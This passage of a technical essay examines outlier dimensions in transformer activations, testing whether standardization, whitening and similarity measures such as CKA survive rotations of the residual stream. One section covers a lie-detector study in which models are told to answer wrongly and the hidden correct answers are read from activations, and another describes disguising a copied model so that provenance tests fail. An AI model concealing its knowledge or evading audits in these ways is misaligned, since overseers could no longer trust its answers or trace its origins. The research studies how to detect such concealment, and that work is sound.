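| A | (10, 1) | (−1, 1) | (7.78, 6.36) | (−0.45, −1.34) |
| B | (10, −1) | (−1, −1) | (6.36, 7.78) | (−1.34, −0.45) |
| C | (14, 1) | (1, 1) | (10.61, 9.19) | (1.34, 0.45) |
| D | (14, −1) | (1, −1) | (9.19, 10.61) | (0.45, 1.34) |

Before standardization, the cosine of A and B is 99/101, or 0.980, in both versions of the model. After standardization, it is 0 in the original coordinates and 0.6 in the rotated ones.

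The disagreement also affects which tokens count as neighbours. Standardizing in the original coordinates gives A a cosine of 0 with both B and C, while standardizing in the rotated coordinates gives it a cosine of 0.6 with B and −0.6 with C. Other rotations give other values, such as a cosine of 0.38 between A and B when the axes are turned by 22.5 degrees instead of 45.

We would get the same 0.6 by only centring the tokens, which means subtracting the mean vector. After centring, A is (−2, 1) and B is (−2, −1), so their cosine is 3/5. In the rotated coordinates, the two standard deviations are equal, so dividing by them shrinks every centred vector by the same factor and doesn't change the angles between them.

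### Why a Hadamard rotation disarms standardization

The same thing happens in a full-sized model. After a rotation *Q*, the variance of new coordinate *j* is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k} Q_{ij}\,Q_{kj}\,\Sigma_{ik}$$

If the old coordinates are uncorrelated, only the terms with *i* = *k* remain. Every entry of a Hadamard matrix has magnitude $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each of these terms is $\sigma_i^2/d$, and every new coordinate has the same variance, the average of the old variances. Standardizing the new coordinates then only centres them and divides them all by the same number, and that division doesn't change cosines.

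Real coordinates are correlated, which adds terms with mixed signs to each new coordinate's variance. With many weakly correlated coordinates, these terms largely cancel, leaving the variances about equal. They may not cancel if a few outlier dimensions rise and fall together. If two such dimensions have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, and hold nearly all the variance between them, half of the new coordinates will have three times the variance of the other half. Standardizing after the rotation then has an effect, but a different one from standardizing before it.

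In the original coordinates, standardization removes an outlier dimension's constant offset and shrinks the variation around it. After a Hadamard rotation, it removes only the offset. Standardizing with and without the rotation may therefore give roughly the same results when the outlier coordinate stays close to 180 at every token, since its value is mostly offset, but not when it swings between large values.

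Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs always commutes with standardization, because each coordinate keeps its own standard deviation. Sweeney proved that these are the only rotations that preserve a model's function when it stores its gains separately and the gains all differ. A researcher who compares only checkpoints of that kind will therefore never run into the problem, which appears once someone folds the gains and rotates.

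### Analyzing a rotated checkpoint

Suppose a developer publishes a quantized model whose weights already include a rotation of the residual stream, as in QuaRot. Cosine similarities would be about as inflated as in the original model, but a researcher who counted outlier dimensions would find few or none, and might conclude that quantization had removed them. Standardizing the activations in the usual way would do little more than centre them, and the results would not be comparable with published results on the original model.

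The remedy is to undo the rotation first, by multiplying the saved activations by $Q^\top$. If the developer hasn't published *Q* but the original model is available, the embedding tables are enough to recover it. If *E* is the original table, the rotated table is $E' = EQ$. Finding the rotation that best maps *E* onto $E'$ is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the best rotation as $UV^\top$, where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $E^\top E'$. This returns *Q* exactly if the columns of *E* are linearly independent, and approximately if the table has also been rounded.

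Without the original model, the basis cannot be identified from the outputs, because they are the same in every basis. A correction that does not depend on the basis is then safer.

### Which corrections pass the invariance test?

Centring and removing the top principal components both commute with rotation, because the mean vector and the principal components rotate with the data.

Whitening multiplies the centred vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes all correlations. If $X_c$ holds the centred vectors, whitening the rotated version gives

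$$X_cQ\,(Q^\top\Sigma Q)^{-1/2} = X_c\,\Sigma^{-1/2}\,Q$$

This is the whitened original times *Q*, so all the angles are the same. Whitening standardizes along the principal components instead of the stored coordinates.

The table applies each correction to the four tokens and then takes the cosine of A and B.

| Correction | Original model | Rotated model | Invariance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | Passes |
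| Centring | 0.6 | 0.6 | Passes |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Centring, then removing the top principal component | −1 | −1 | Passes |
| Standardization | 0 | 0.6 | Fails |
| Clipping every value to between −3 and 3 | 0.8 | 1 | Fails |
| Replacing values by their rank within the token | 1 | 0.8 | Fails |
| Subtracting each token's own average | 1 | −1 | Fails |
| Deleting the first coordinate | −1 | 1 | Fails |

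Rotation also preserves Euclidean distance, so A and B are 2 apart in both models. Subtracting each token's own average is the step in LayerNorm that does not commute with a general rotation, unlike centring, which does. Pearson correlation between two tokens' vectors also subtracts each vector's average, so rotation can change the correlation but not the cosine similarity.

Centring, whitening and removing a principal component all pass the test, but the cosine between A and B is 0.6, 0 and −1 respectively. A researcher needs some other reason to choose among them.

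Leaving out the affected tokens or dividing each token's vector by its length also helps with massive activations. Both corrections pass the test because they act on whole tokens and so do not depend on the coordinates.

### Comparing two models

The same test applies to measures that compare one model with another. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists the invariances of more than thirty such measures. The table below lists some of these measures and why each passes or fails.

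| Measure | How it compares two models | Rotation test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Compares their centred Gram matrices | Passes |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Finds the rotation that brings them closest, then measures the remaining distance | Passes |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Finds the directions in each that correlate best with directions in the other | Passes |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Checks whether each input has the same neighbours, by cosine or distance | Passes |
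| Correlation matching | Pairs each coordinate of one with a coordinate of the other | Fails |
| Soft matching | Pairs coordinates, allowing shared matches | Fails |
| Representational similarity analysis with Pearson correlation | Compares tables of correlations between inputs | Fails |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Weights the CCA directions by their overlap with individual coordinates | Fails |

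Correlation matching fails even on the four tokens. When we compare the model with its own rotated copy, the best pairing of coordinates has an average correlation of 0.67, although the two models are functionally identical. Projection-weighted CCA also fails, though less obviously, because it computes its weights by summing absolute values over the coordinates, and rotation changes that sum. Kornblith and colleagues show that replacing the absolute values and the correlations with their squares turns the measure into linear regression, which rotation doesn't affect.

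For centred activations *X* and *Y* from two models on the same inputs, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, each read as one long list of numbers. Since a rotation leaves a Gram matrix unchanged, we can rotate either model, or both differently, without affecting the score. *AttnDiff* (2026) includes a proof of this, and adds that the score also ignores one common scale but not, in general, separate scales for each coordinate.

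CKA centres the activations, so an outlier dimension with a constant value has no influence on it, but one that varies a lot does. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of principal components. In this form, it measures how well each component of one model lines up with each component of the other, weighting every pair by the product of their variances. Suppose two models each have half of their variance in one direction, which both use in the same way, and the other half spread evenly over 100 directions that they do not share. CKA is then 0.99, which implies that the models are nearly identical. A version of Procrustes rescaled to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.5, which implies that they are half alike, because it doesn't square the variances. The scores differ this much even though both measures pass the invariance test.

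A single token with a very long vector can have an even larger effect. Suppose two models each give the first of 1,000 tokens a vector of length 2,600, and give each of the other 999 a vector of length 20 at right angles to it. Linear CKA between the models is above 0.99 even if they arrange those 999 tokens in unrelated ways, and rotating the vectors will not lower it.

Similarity measures disagree in the same way on real models. In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023) compared the last layers of 11 models with about 7 billion parameters each. They chose measures that ignore rotation, reasoning that anyone could rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match. The rank correlation between the results of four such measures averaged only 0.35 on commonsense questions, compared with 0.65 on programming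 tasks.

### Why not ignore rescaling as well?

Kornblith and colleagues showed that a similarity measure invariant to both rotation and the scaling of individual coordinates is invariant to every invertible linear transformation. Such a measure would correct for outliers if they are a problem of scale, but it would also miss any other difference that an invertible linear transformation can remove.

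If a similarity measure is unchanged by rotations and by rescaling individual coordinates, it is unchanged by every invertible linear map. Any invertible matrix *A* has a singular value decomposition $A = USV^\top$, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and *S* rescales individual coordinates. We can therefore remove $V^\top$, then *S*, then *U* from $XA = XUSV^\top$ without changing the score, which leaves *X*.

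A measure that is invariant to every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between models when there are at least as many coordinates as examples. Let the rows of *X* and *Y* be two models' vectors for the same *n* examples in *p* dimensions, with *p* ≥ *n*, and suppose each model's vectors are linearly independent. We can extend both sets of vectors to bases of the full space, and some invertible matrix *A* maps the first basis onto the second, so *XA* = *Y*. The measure therefore scores any two such models as identical. With 200 texts and 4,096 coordinates, the score would contain no information about either model.

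Kornblith and colleagues' second objection applies even when there are many examples. Networks trained from different random starting points tend to agree on their largest principal components. A measure that ignores all scale gives a pair of networks that match only in their large components the same score as a pair that match only in their small ones.

They therefore recommended ignoring rotation and one common scale, and nothing more. They argued from intuitions about similarity and from the way networks train, but their recommendation fits the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer remarkably well. The only linear changes that pass through its normalization are a rotation times a common factor. (Centring goes a little further, because adding a constant vector to the stream can change a model's outputs. Klabunde and colleagues ran their comparison both with and without it and got similar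 results.)

After the normalization, CKA's invariance to rotation no longer covers every change that preserves the model's function, because the next weight matrix can absorb any invertible linear map. Two functionally identical models, one with its gains folded into that matrix and one without, can therefore have different CKA scores if a researcher records the activations after the gains. A measure invariant to all such maps would fail when examples are scarce.

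### Is whitening a safe substitute for standardization?

This argument applies to whitening. After whitening, any similarity measure that is unchanged by rotation is also unchanged by any invertible linear map of the original vectors. If there are at least as many coordinates as tokens, and the *n* centred tokens span *n* − 1 dimensions, the most they can, whitening places all the tokens at equal distances from one another. The cosine between any two tokens is then −1/(*n* − 1). For 200 tokens, that is about −0.005 for every pair, in every such model.

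With enough tokens, whitening is more defensible than the theory alone suggests, but it did poorly in a sanity check by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a small image-recognition network from different starting points and measured how often the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. CCA, which in effect whitens both sets of activations before comparing them, did so at most 10.6% of the time.

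When they repeated the check on ten translation transformers, using 75,804 tokens, the gap largely closed and in places reversed:

| Measure | Before the gains | After the gains | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| CKA with a distance-based kernel | 92.3% | 96.5% | 98.1% |

On the residual stream, CCA beat linear CKA by more than 20 percentage points. The third measure, which replaces dot products with a function that decreases with distance, did best (its figures are for one of the three widths tested). Rotation doesn't affect it, but it keeps information about scale. The models were small encoders that predate large language models, and matching layers is a limited test of a measure. Still, the results give no reason to reject whitening when tokens far outnumber coordinates.

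The gains column shows that applying the gains raised linear CKA's accuracy by 17 points, so the gains' relative sizes contain structure that recurs from one trained copy to the next. CCA is invariant to rescaling, so it cannot use this structure and its score stayed the same.

Some methods compromise between full whitening and none. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a family of "shape metrics" with a setting between 0 and 1, where 0 means full whitening and 1 means centring alone. All of them commute with rotation. Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar adjustable measure between CCA and CKA, but considered it less useful for exploratory work because someone has to choose the setting. SVCCA discards the smallest principal components before applying CCA. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that SVCCA is invariant to rotation and common scaling but not to every invertible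 map, because such a map can change which components remain. None of these methods requires knowing which coordinates the model was trained in, so each is a candidate for anyone who wants the effect of standardization on a checkpoint of unknown history.

### Tests of whether one model derives from another

The invariance test is useful in disputes over copied models. Someone who passes off an open model as original work can rotate or reorder its coordinates without making it perform worse. A test for whether one model was derived from another is of little use if these changes defeat it, so researchers in this field routinely check their tests against changes that preserve a model's outputs.

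In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) disguised a copy of Llama-2-7B by rotating the residual stream, reordering the feed-forward neurons, replacing the gains and rescaling some matrices. They proved that these changes leave the outputs the same. Two of their tests rely on neuron 17 in one model corresponding to neuron 17 in the other. For ordinary fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, these tests gave *p*-values too small for the computer to represent. For the disguised copy, they gave 0.517 and 0.323, as one would expect from unrelated models.

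Zhu and colleagues show that a rotation combined with new gains defeats an earlier test by other researchers, which compares products of weight matrices chosen so that simple disguises cancel out. The test's similarity scores were about 1 for fine-tuned models but between 0.08 and 0.10 for the disguised copy, which is within the range for unrelated models.

Their more robust test uses the gated feed-forward block, where activations cannot be rotated arbitrarily. The block's neurons can be reordered but not mixed, and Zhu and colleagues conjecture that both branches must follow the same order. The test matches the neurons of two models twice, once by their activations in the gated branch and once by those in the ungated branch, and checks whether the two matchings agree. On the disguised copy they agreed almost perfectly, and the test's result was again too small to represent.

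Other tests use quantities that a disguise cannot change. *SELF* (2025) uses the singular values of the product of the query and key matrices. Multiplying that product by an orthogonal matrix on either side leaves its singular values unchanged. If the model stores its normalization gains separately, a tester has to fold them into the weights first, because moving gains between the normalization and the weights changes the singular values. *FNF* (2026) also checks its test against reordering and rescaling on four models, including LLaMA2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B.

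CKA is an obvious candidate for this job. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compared Llama-2-7B with other models on 200 questions and found an average CKA of 0.96 for its descendants and 0.24 for unrelated models. Reordering the coordinates left the score at exactly 1. (They did not try general rotations, although the mathematics covers them. Their reordering also sent a comparison of the models' logits to 0, which suggests that it scrambled the outputs as well.)

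Passing that check doesn't make CKA a reliable test of descent. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, computed CKA for two independent sets of random numbers. With 200 examples and 8,192 coordinates, the score was 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so both Gram matrices are close to diagonal and look alike. A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal gave a score of 0.001.

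However, the correction did not show which real models derive from one another. Tang and colleagues found that corrected CKA still ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across seven models that do not derive from one another. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, so much of the similarity comes from training. They then applied Zhang and colleagues' method, with the corrected formula, to the base and instruction-tuned versions of all seven. Qwen3-1.7B scored lower with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674) than with Qwen2.5-7B (0.685), from which it does not derive.

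## What does standardization improve, and how is the improvement measured?

Standardization improves analyses in which large coordinates automatically count for more, such as cosine similarity or a difference between averages. It does much less for classifiers that learn their own weights. Researchers have mostly measured the improvement against something they already know, such as human ratings of word similarity, the correct answers to questions, or which models share an ancestor. These checks can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model weights its coordinates equally, as standardization does.

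### How much one coordinate contributes to cosine similarity

Standardizing a transformer's activations goes back to Timkey and van Schijndel, who studied four models with 768 coordinates and 12 layers each. They drew 500,000 random pairs from a sample of 85,000 Wikipedia tokens and split the pairs' average cosine similarity into one term per coordinate. If every coordinate contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the total.

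They then removed the largest contributor and recomputed all the cosines. The last column below is the squared correlation between the old and new values, which measures the share of variation in the original cosines that the other 767 coordinates can explain. Word2Vec and GloVe are older models that give each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers.

| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without it |
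|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 2.8% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 98.7% |

The two percentages measure different problems. A coordinate with a large constant value raises every cosine but barely changes the ranking of the pairs, so a researcher could still tell which tokens are most alike. The top coordinate in GPT-2's last layer behaves roughly like this. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate also varies a lot between tokens, and removing it produces cosines almost unrelated to the original ones.

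Removing three coordinates from GPT-2's last layer also lowers the explained variation, to 23.2%. (The published figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every layer of all four transformers, so this figure may be for five.) A few coordinates can dominate Euclidean distance too. In GPT-2's ninth layer, distances computed without the few highest-variance coordinates explained only 0.2% of the variation in the original distances.

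These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between tokens that came first in their texts was above 0.99, whatever the words were. For other tokens, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. A high cosine between two first tokens is therefore no evidence that they have similar meanings.

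Outlier dimensions had already misled researchers. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that in the later layers of some models, two uses of the same word were hardly more similar than two random words, which suggested that context had almost replaced the word's identity. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the analysis with five coordinates removed, uses of the same word were more similar than random words in every layer, and the average cosine similarity of random pairs never exceeded 0.25.

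### Which correction agrees best with human ratings?

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether a correction made cosine similarity more informative by comparing the model's similarities with human ratings. They used four datasets (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500) that list pairs of words with an average human score for how similar or related they are. The comparison covered 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. They represented each word by averaging the model's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences containing it, then computed the rank correlation between the model's similarities and the human scores at each layer.

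They compared four corrections: standardization, centring, all-but-the-top and Spearman correlation. All-but-the-top, which Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 for fixed word vectors, centres the vectors and then removes the largest principal components. The suggested number to remove is one per hundred coordinates, which here meant seven. Spearman correlation uses each value's rank within its vector, so however large an outlier is, it ranks only one place above the next largest value.

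Standardization improved agreement the most, raising it in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Using ranks also raised agreement in all layers, but often by less.

Centring helped substantially in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The outliers vary widely in those layers, and subtracting a constant does not reduce variation, so one to three coordinates still determined which pairs looked similar.

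All-but-the-top generally worked too, but it left the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 about as poor as before. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of removed components helped much. In RoBERTa, removing one component worked better than removing seven. This sensitivity to the number of components is a problem because a researcher without human ratings has no obvious way to choose it.

Earlier work had found that agreement between cosine similarity and human judgments fell sharply in the last layers, and some researchers inferred that those layers hold specialized information for predicting the next token instead of general word meaning. After correction, agreement in the last layers was as high as in the middle ones, and sometimes higher. The last layers did contain information about general word meaning, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the cosine similarities.

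Of the four corrections tested, only centring and all-but-the-top commute with rotation, and so don't depend on the model's coordinates. They are the ones that failed in some of the last layers. Whitening also commutes with rotation but was not tested, so we don't know whether it would have matched standardization on these ratings.

### What the ratings leave open

Agreement with human ratings is good evidence that a model's activations contain information about word meaning, but it reveals little about how much the model relies on that information. Suppose one coordinate tracks meaning closely but has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the next weight matrix has near-zero weights on it. Standardization multiplies the coordinate by 100, which raises agreement with human ratings even though the model makes almost no use of the coordinate.

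Conversely, a model may depend heavily on a coordinate that marks the start of a text. Because the raters judged only meaning, a correction that nearly erases this coordinate doesn't reduce agreement with their scores and may well increase it. Averaging over hundreds of sentences also removes most of what is specific to one use of a word, which is much of what a transformer computes.

Timkey and van Schijndel also argued for standardizing because a similarity measure should reflect the whole vector, and the raw measure reflects only one to five coordinates. Other coordinates dominate the model's predictions, so the raw measure can't be defended as a reflection of what the model relies on. They concluded that any analysis based on similarity needs some correction of this kind, even when the goal isn't to improve task performance.

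I think their evidence is much stronger against the raw weighting than in favour of equal weights. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a model uses all 768 coordinates equally. They present standardization only as a trivially simple fix, and would rather have models that don't develop outlier coordinates.

### Reading out an answer that a model conceals

In more recent work, researchers can often measure improvement more reliably because they know the right answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, instructs models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly and then tries to recover the right answer from their activations. The method records the activation at the last token of each option. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, it subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from the activation of the correct one, then averages these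 differences across questions to get a single direction. For a new question, it picks the option whose activation has the largest dot product with that direction.

On Gemma-3, this readout's accuracy was 0.389 with raw activations and 0.735 with standardized ones, where guessing would give 0.25. Dingeto also uses the method to check whether unlearning, which is training meant to delete knowledge, has worked. Unlearning lowered the score of another model, gemma-2-9b, from 0.85 to 0.39, and Dingeto takes such a drop as evidence that the knowledge is gone. An intact Gemma-3 scores about the same without standardization, so an audit could wrongly conclude that its knowledge had been deleted. A control gives some protection against this mistake, because the raw readout also did badly on Gemma-3 (0.34) when the model answered honestly, which points to a fault in the readout.

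Standardization cannot have added the missing information, because anyone can reverse it. In fact, every linear readout of standardized activations is also a linear readout of the raw ones. If the readout gives weight $w_i$ to standardized coordinate *i*, its score is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\,x_i \;-\; \text{constant}$$

Weights $w_i/\sigma_i$ therefore give the same scores on the raw data. Standardization changes which of the available readouts a method selects.

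Dingeto's method selects its weights by a simple rule. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average difference between correct and wrong options in coordinate *i*. On raw activations, the weight is $\Delta_i$. On standardized activations, the difference becomes $\Delta_i/\sigma_i$, and applying that weight to a coordinate already divided by $\sigma_i$ amounts to a raw weight of $\Delta_i/\sigma_i^2$. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 100 thus loses a factor of 10,000 relative to one with a standard deviation of 1. (Subtracting the mean has no effect here, since it shifts the scores of all the options equally.)

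Suppose two coordinates are independent and normally distributed within each group of options, correct and wrong. The first is an outlier with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean difference of 5 between the groups. The second has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean difference of 2. The raw rule uses the mean differences as weights, 5 and 2. The groups' average scores then differ by 29, but the outlier gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 500, so the rule classifies only 51% of options correctly. The standardized rule is equivalent to weights of 0.0005 and 2 on the raw coordinates, and it classifies 84% correctly. Either rule's scores can be computed from the raw or the standardized data by adjusting the weights.

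The gain on Gemma-3 shows that the concealed answer is present and that the raw rule was a poor way to find it. It does not show whether the model uses the direction, which Dingeto tested on other models. Adding the direction to the activations of a wrong option made gemma-2-9b choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. A similar test on phi-4 gave 12.2%.

### When trained classifiers do not need it

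A method that fits its weights to the data can often compensate for scale. Ordinary least squares with a constant term gives exactly the same predictions before and after standardization if the data determine the weights uniquely. When a coordinate becomes 100 times smaller, its fitted weight becomes 100 times larger.

Most practical classifiers also penalize large weights, and then scale matters again. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Write $v_i = w_i/\sigma_i$ for the weight on raw coordinate *i*. Penalizing the standardized weights amounts to

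$$\sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,v_i^2$$

whereas fitting on raw data penalizes $\sum_i v_i^2$. With the raw penalty, outlier dimensions are cheap to use, because a tiny weight on a huge coordinate already has a large effect on the score. Standardization removes this advantage. Dingeto reports that a logistic classifier trained on standardized activations did about as well as the simple rule, but gives no result for one trained on raw activations, so we can't tell how much of the gap training alone would have closed.

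Standardization makes almost no difference for some classifiers. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict whether a model's answer to a question would be correct, using the model's activations at the first token of the answer. On trivia questions, the best layer of each of six models gave an accuracy of between 68% and 79%. They found "virtually identical" performance with and without standardization, and concluded that the classifier is robust to the size of the activations.

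That result follows from how random forests work. A forest consists of decision trees, which split examples by testing one coordinate at a time, such as whether coordinate 17 is greater than 3. After standardization, the equivalent test is whether the coordinate is greater than $(3-\mu_{17})/\sigma_{17}$, and exactly the same examples pass. The trees can make the same splits either way, however extreme the outliers are, so the comparison is no evidence that outliers are harmless to other methods. Rotation would affect a forest, though, because each test uses a single coordinate.

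Dingeto's standardized rule depends on the coordinates as well. A coordinate-independent version would use the full covariance matrix instead of the separate variances, giving the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, which is the same as whitening first. Estimating that matrix takes more activations than there are coordinates, usually several thousand. Dingeto's method needed only ten questions to reach an accuracy of 0.82 on gemma-2-9b, so standardization may be the only practical choice of the two when data is limited.

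### Reporting both versions

Some analyses have no right answer to check against. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, asked how a model represents a word such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They averaged the activations of each word in each class and split the average into four parts:

$$M(\text{word},\text{class}) = \mu + \alpha(\text{word}) + \beta(\text{class}) + \gamma(\text{word},\text{class})$$

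Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha$ is the part a word has in either class, and $\beta$ is the part shared by all nouns or all verbs. The interaction $\gamma$ is the part specific to a word in one class, such as "walk" as a verb. They measured each part's share of the total squared length, excluding $\mu$. They also measured the overlap between words and classes, which is the fraction of the word part that lies along the class direction.

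One study divided every coordinate by its standard deviation out of concern about outlier dimensions. It also reports the raw results for 78 words in the last layer of six models. Each table cell gives the raw value followed by the standardized value.

| Model | Interaction share | Class share | Word–class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 0.095 → 0.095 | 0.074 → 0.072 | 0.0053 → 0.0052 |
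| BabyLM 350M | 0.122 → 0.122 | 0.068 → 0.066 | 0.0061 → 0.0056 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 0.104 → 0.104 | 0.051 → 0.050 | 0.0036 → 0.0035 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.228 → 0.231 | 0.089 → 0.078 | 0.0081 → 0.0058 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.242 → 0.244 | 0.123 → 0.098 | 0.0195 → 0.0067 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.238 → 0.242 | 0.124 → 0.086 | 0.0234 → 0.0055 |

Standardization doesn't change the main finding, that a substantial part of the representation is specific to a word in a class. It changes hardly any of the results for the BabyLM models, but in Pythia 1.4B it reduces the overlap between word and class information by three quarters. After standardization, the overlap also no longer rises with the size of the Pythia model. In the raw data it nearly triples from the smallest model to the largest, which might suggest that larger models mix the two kinds of information more. The overlap is small with or without standardization,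 so Houghton and colleagues' description of words and classes as nearly orthogonal still holds.

The shares are more stable than the overlap because each share of squared length is a weighted average of the same share computed in each coordinate separately, and standardization changes only the weights, which are the coordinates' total squared lengths. The interaction share barely moves, so the coordinates that lose weight must have, on average, about the same interaction share as the rest. The class share drops, so their class share must be higher. The overlap is more fragile because it depends on an angle. If a single large coordinate contributes to both the word part and the class direction, it can make the two point in similar directions even when they point in different directions across all the other coordinates.

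Neither column is the correct one. Houghton and colleagues did not test which version better matches the model's behaviour, although they compared the shares in the last layer with those in the model's output. Publishing both columns takes almost no extra work and at least lets readers see which claims depend on the choice.

### Distances and the spread of activations

Taking ranks does not always remove the need for standardization. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compares two models by the order in which inputs join into clusters. The method computes the distance between every pair of inputs, links the closest inputs first until all are connected, then computes a rank correlation between the two models over the linked pairs. Since only ranks enter the final score, a few extreme distances can't dominate it. But outlier dimensions distort the comparison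 before the ranks are taken, because they determine the distances themselves.

Wang and Hu call standardization crucial for their measure. When they compared models on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs without it, the scores were surprisingly low, especially for the Llama family. They judge a measure by whether it gives related models high scores. With standardization, their measure gave a high score to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a DeepSeek model distilled from it, while CKA gave the pair a low score. However, they describe standardization only for their own measure. If they computed CKA on raw activations, part of the difference between the two measures may come from standardization. They also describe standardization as normalization "across the feature dimension", which could mean averaging over the coordinates of one input. That would leave an outlier as large relative to the other coordinates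 as before.

For a measure of how widely activations spread, full standardization would be a poor check. Chakraborty and colleagues, who only reduced the weight of the outlier dimensions, rank models partly by the participation ratio. With $\lambda_i$ for the variances along the principal components, the unscaled ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and 1 if a single component has all of it. Suppose one coordinate is 2,500 at one token in a thousand, and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 0.5. If all the coordinates are uncorrelated, the ratio is about 1.4. Standardization raises it to the maximum, 4,096, but would do the same for any 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates, so it removes much of what the ratio is supposed to measure along with the outlier.

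They also find that in all eight models the participation ratio drops to its minimum in the middle layers and rises again near the end, which they interpret as the model compressing its representation. Massive activations could produce the same pattern without any compression at ordinary tokens, since in the Llama models these activations appear in an early layer and vanish just before the output. Computing the ratio with and without the affected tokens would distinguish between the two explanations.

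### Returning an edit to the model

Researchers sometimes learn a direction from standardized activations and then want to know how pushing the model along it changes the model's behavior. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) look for directions that account for changes in a sentence's meaning but respond little to paraphrase. They standardize every coordinate with fixed statistics from a body of text, learn the directions from the standardized activations, and report that these have causal effects on the model's predictions.

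Any such experiment needs a conversion, because the model's weights expect raw activations. If the edit adds $\delta_i$ to standardized coordinate *i*, the matching change to the raw activation is

$$x_i \;\to\; x_i + \sigma_i\,\delta_i$$

The means cancel. When $\delta = 0$, the model receives its original activation, so standardizing and converting back does not by itself change the model's behavior.

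Converting results from standardized to raw coordinates is easy to get wrong, because weights for reading a coordinate must be divided by its standard deviation, while edits must be multiplied by it. For an outlier with a standard deviation of 100, dividing the edit instead of multiplying it makes it 10,000 times too small in that coordinate. The conversion also multiplies approximation errors by the standard deviation. If a method reconstructs the standardized activation with an error of 0.1 in every coordinate, the raw error is 0.1 where the standard deviation is 1 and 10 in the outlier.

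Standardization also changes the angles between directions. Ahtesham and Zhong encourage their directions to be nearly perpendicular, so that each captures something different. But if two dimensions have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the perpendicular standardized directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) correspond to raw edits of (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. Two edits that look independent in the analysis would push the model in almost the same direction.

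## What does the model lose when outlier dimensions are removed?

A model can lose almost none or nearly all of its ability to predict text, depending on the model, how many layers the removal covers and what replaces the large values. In several models, replacing the values with their average does little harm, so most of the damage from removal comes from losing a constant that later layers depend on. Outlier dimensions also determine how large every other coordinate is after normalization, and in some models they carry information about the next word.

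### Little effect at one late layer

Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's predictions. They set one coordinate to zero at one layer and measured how far the predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(t)$ is the probability the model originally gives to token *t*, and $P'(t)$ is the probability it gives after the change, then

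$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{P'(t)}$$

This measure is 0 if the predictions are the same and grows as they differ more. It was averaged over 10,000 predictions for each coordinate in each of the last four layers of GPT-2, XLNet, BERT and RoBERTa.

In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity made only "vanishingly small changes" to the model's behaviour. These coordinates include one in XLNet that accounts for 97% of the average cosine. The mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on behaviour was milder in BERT.

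### Large damage across many layers

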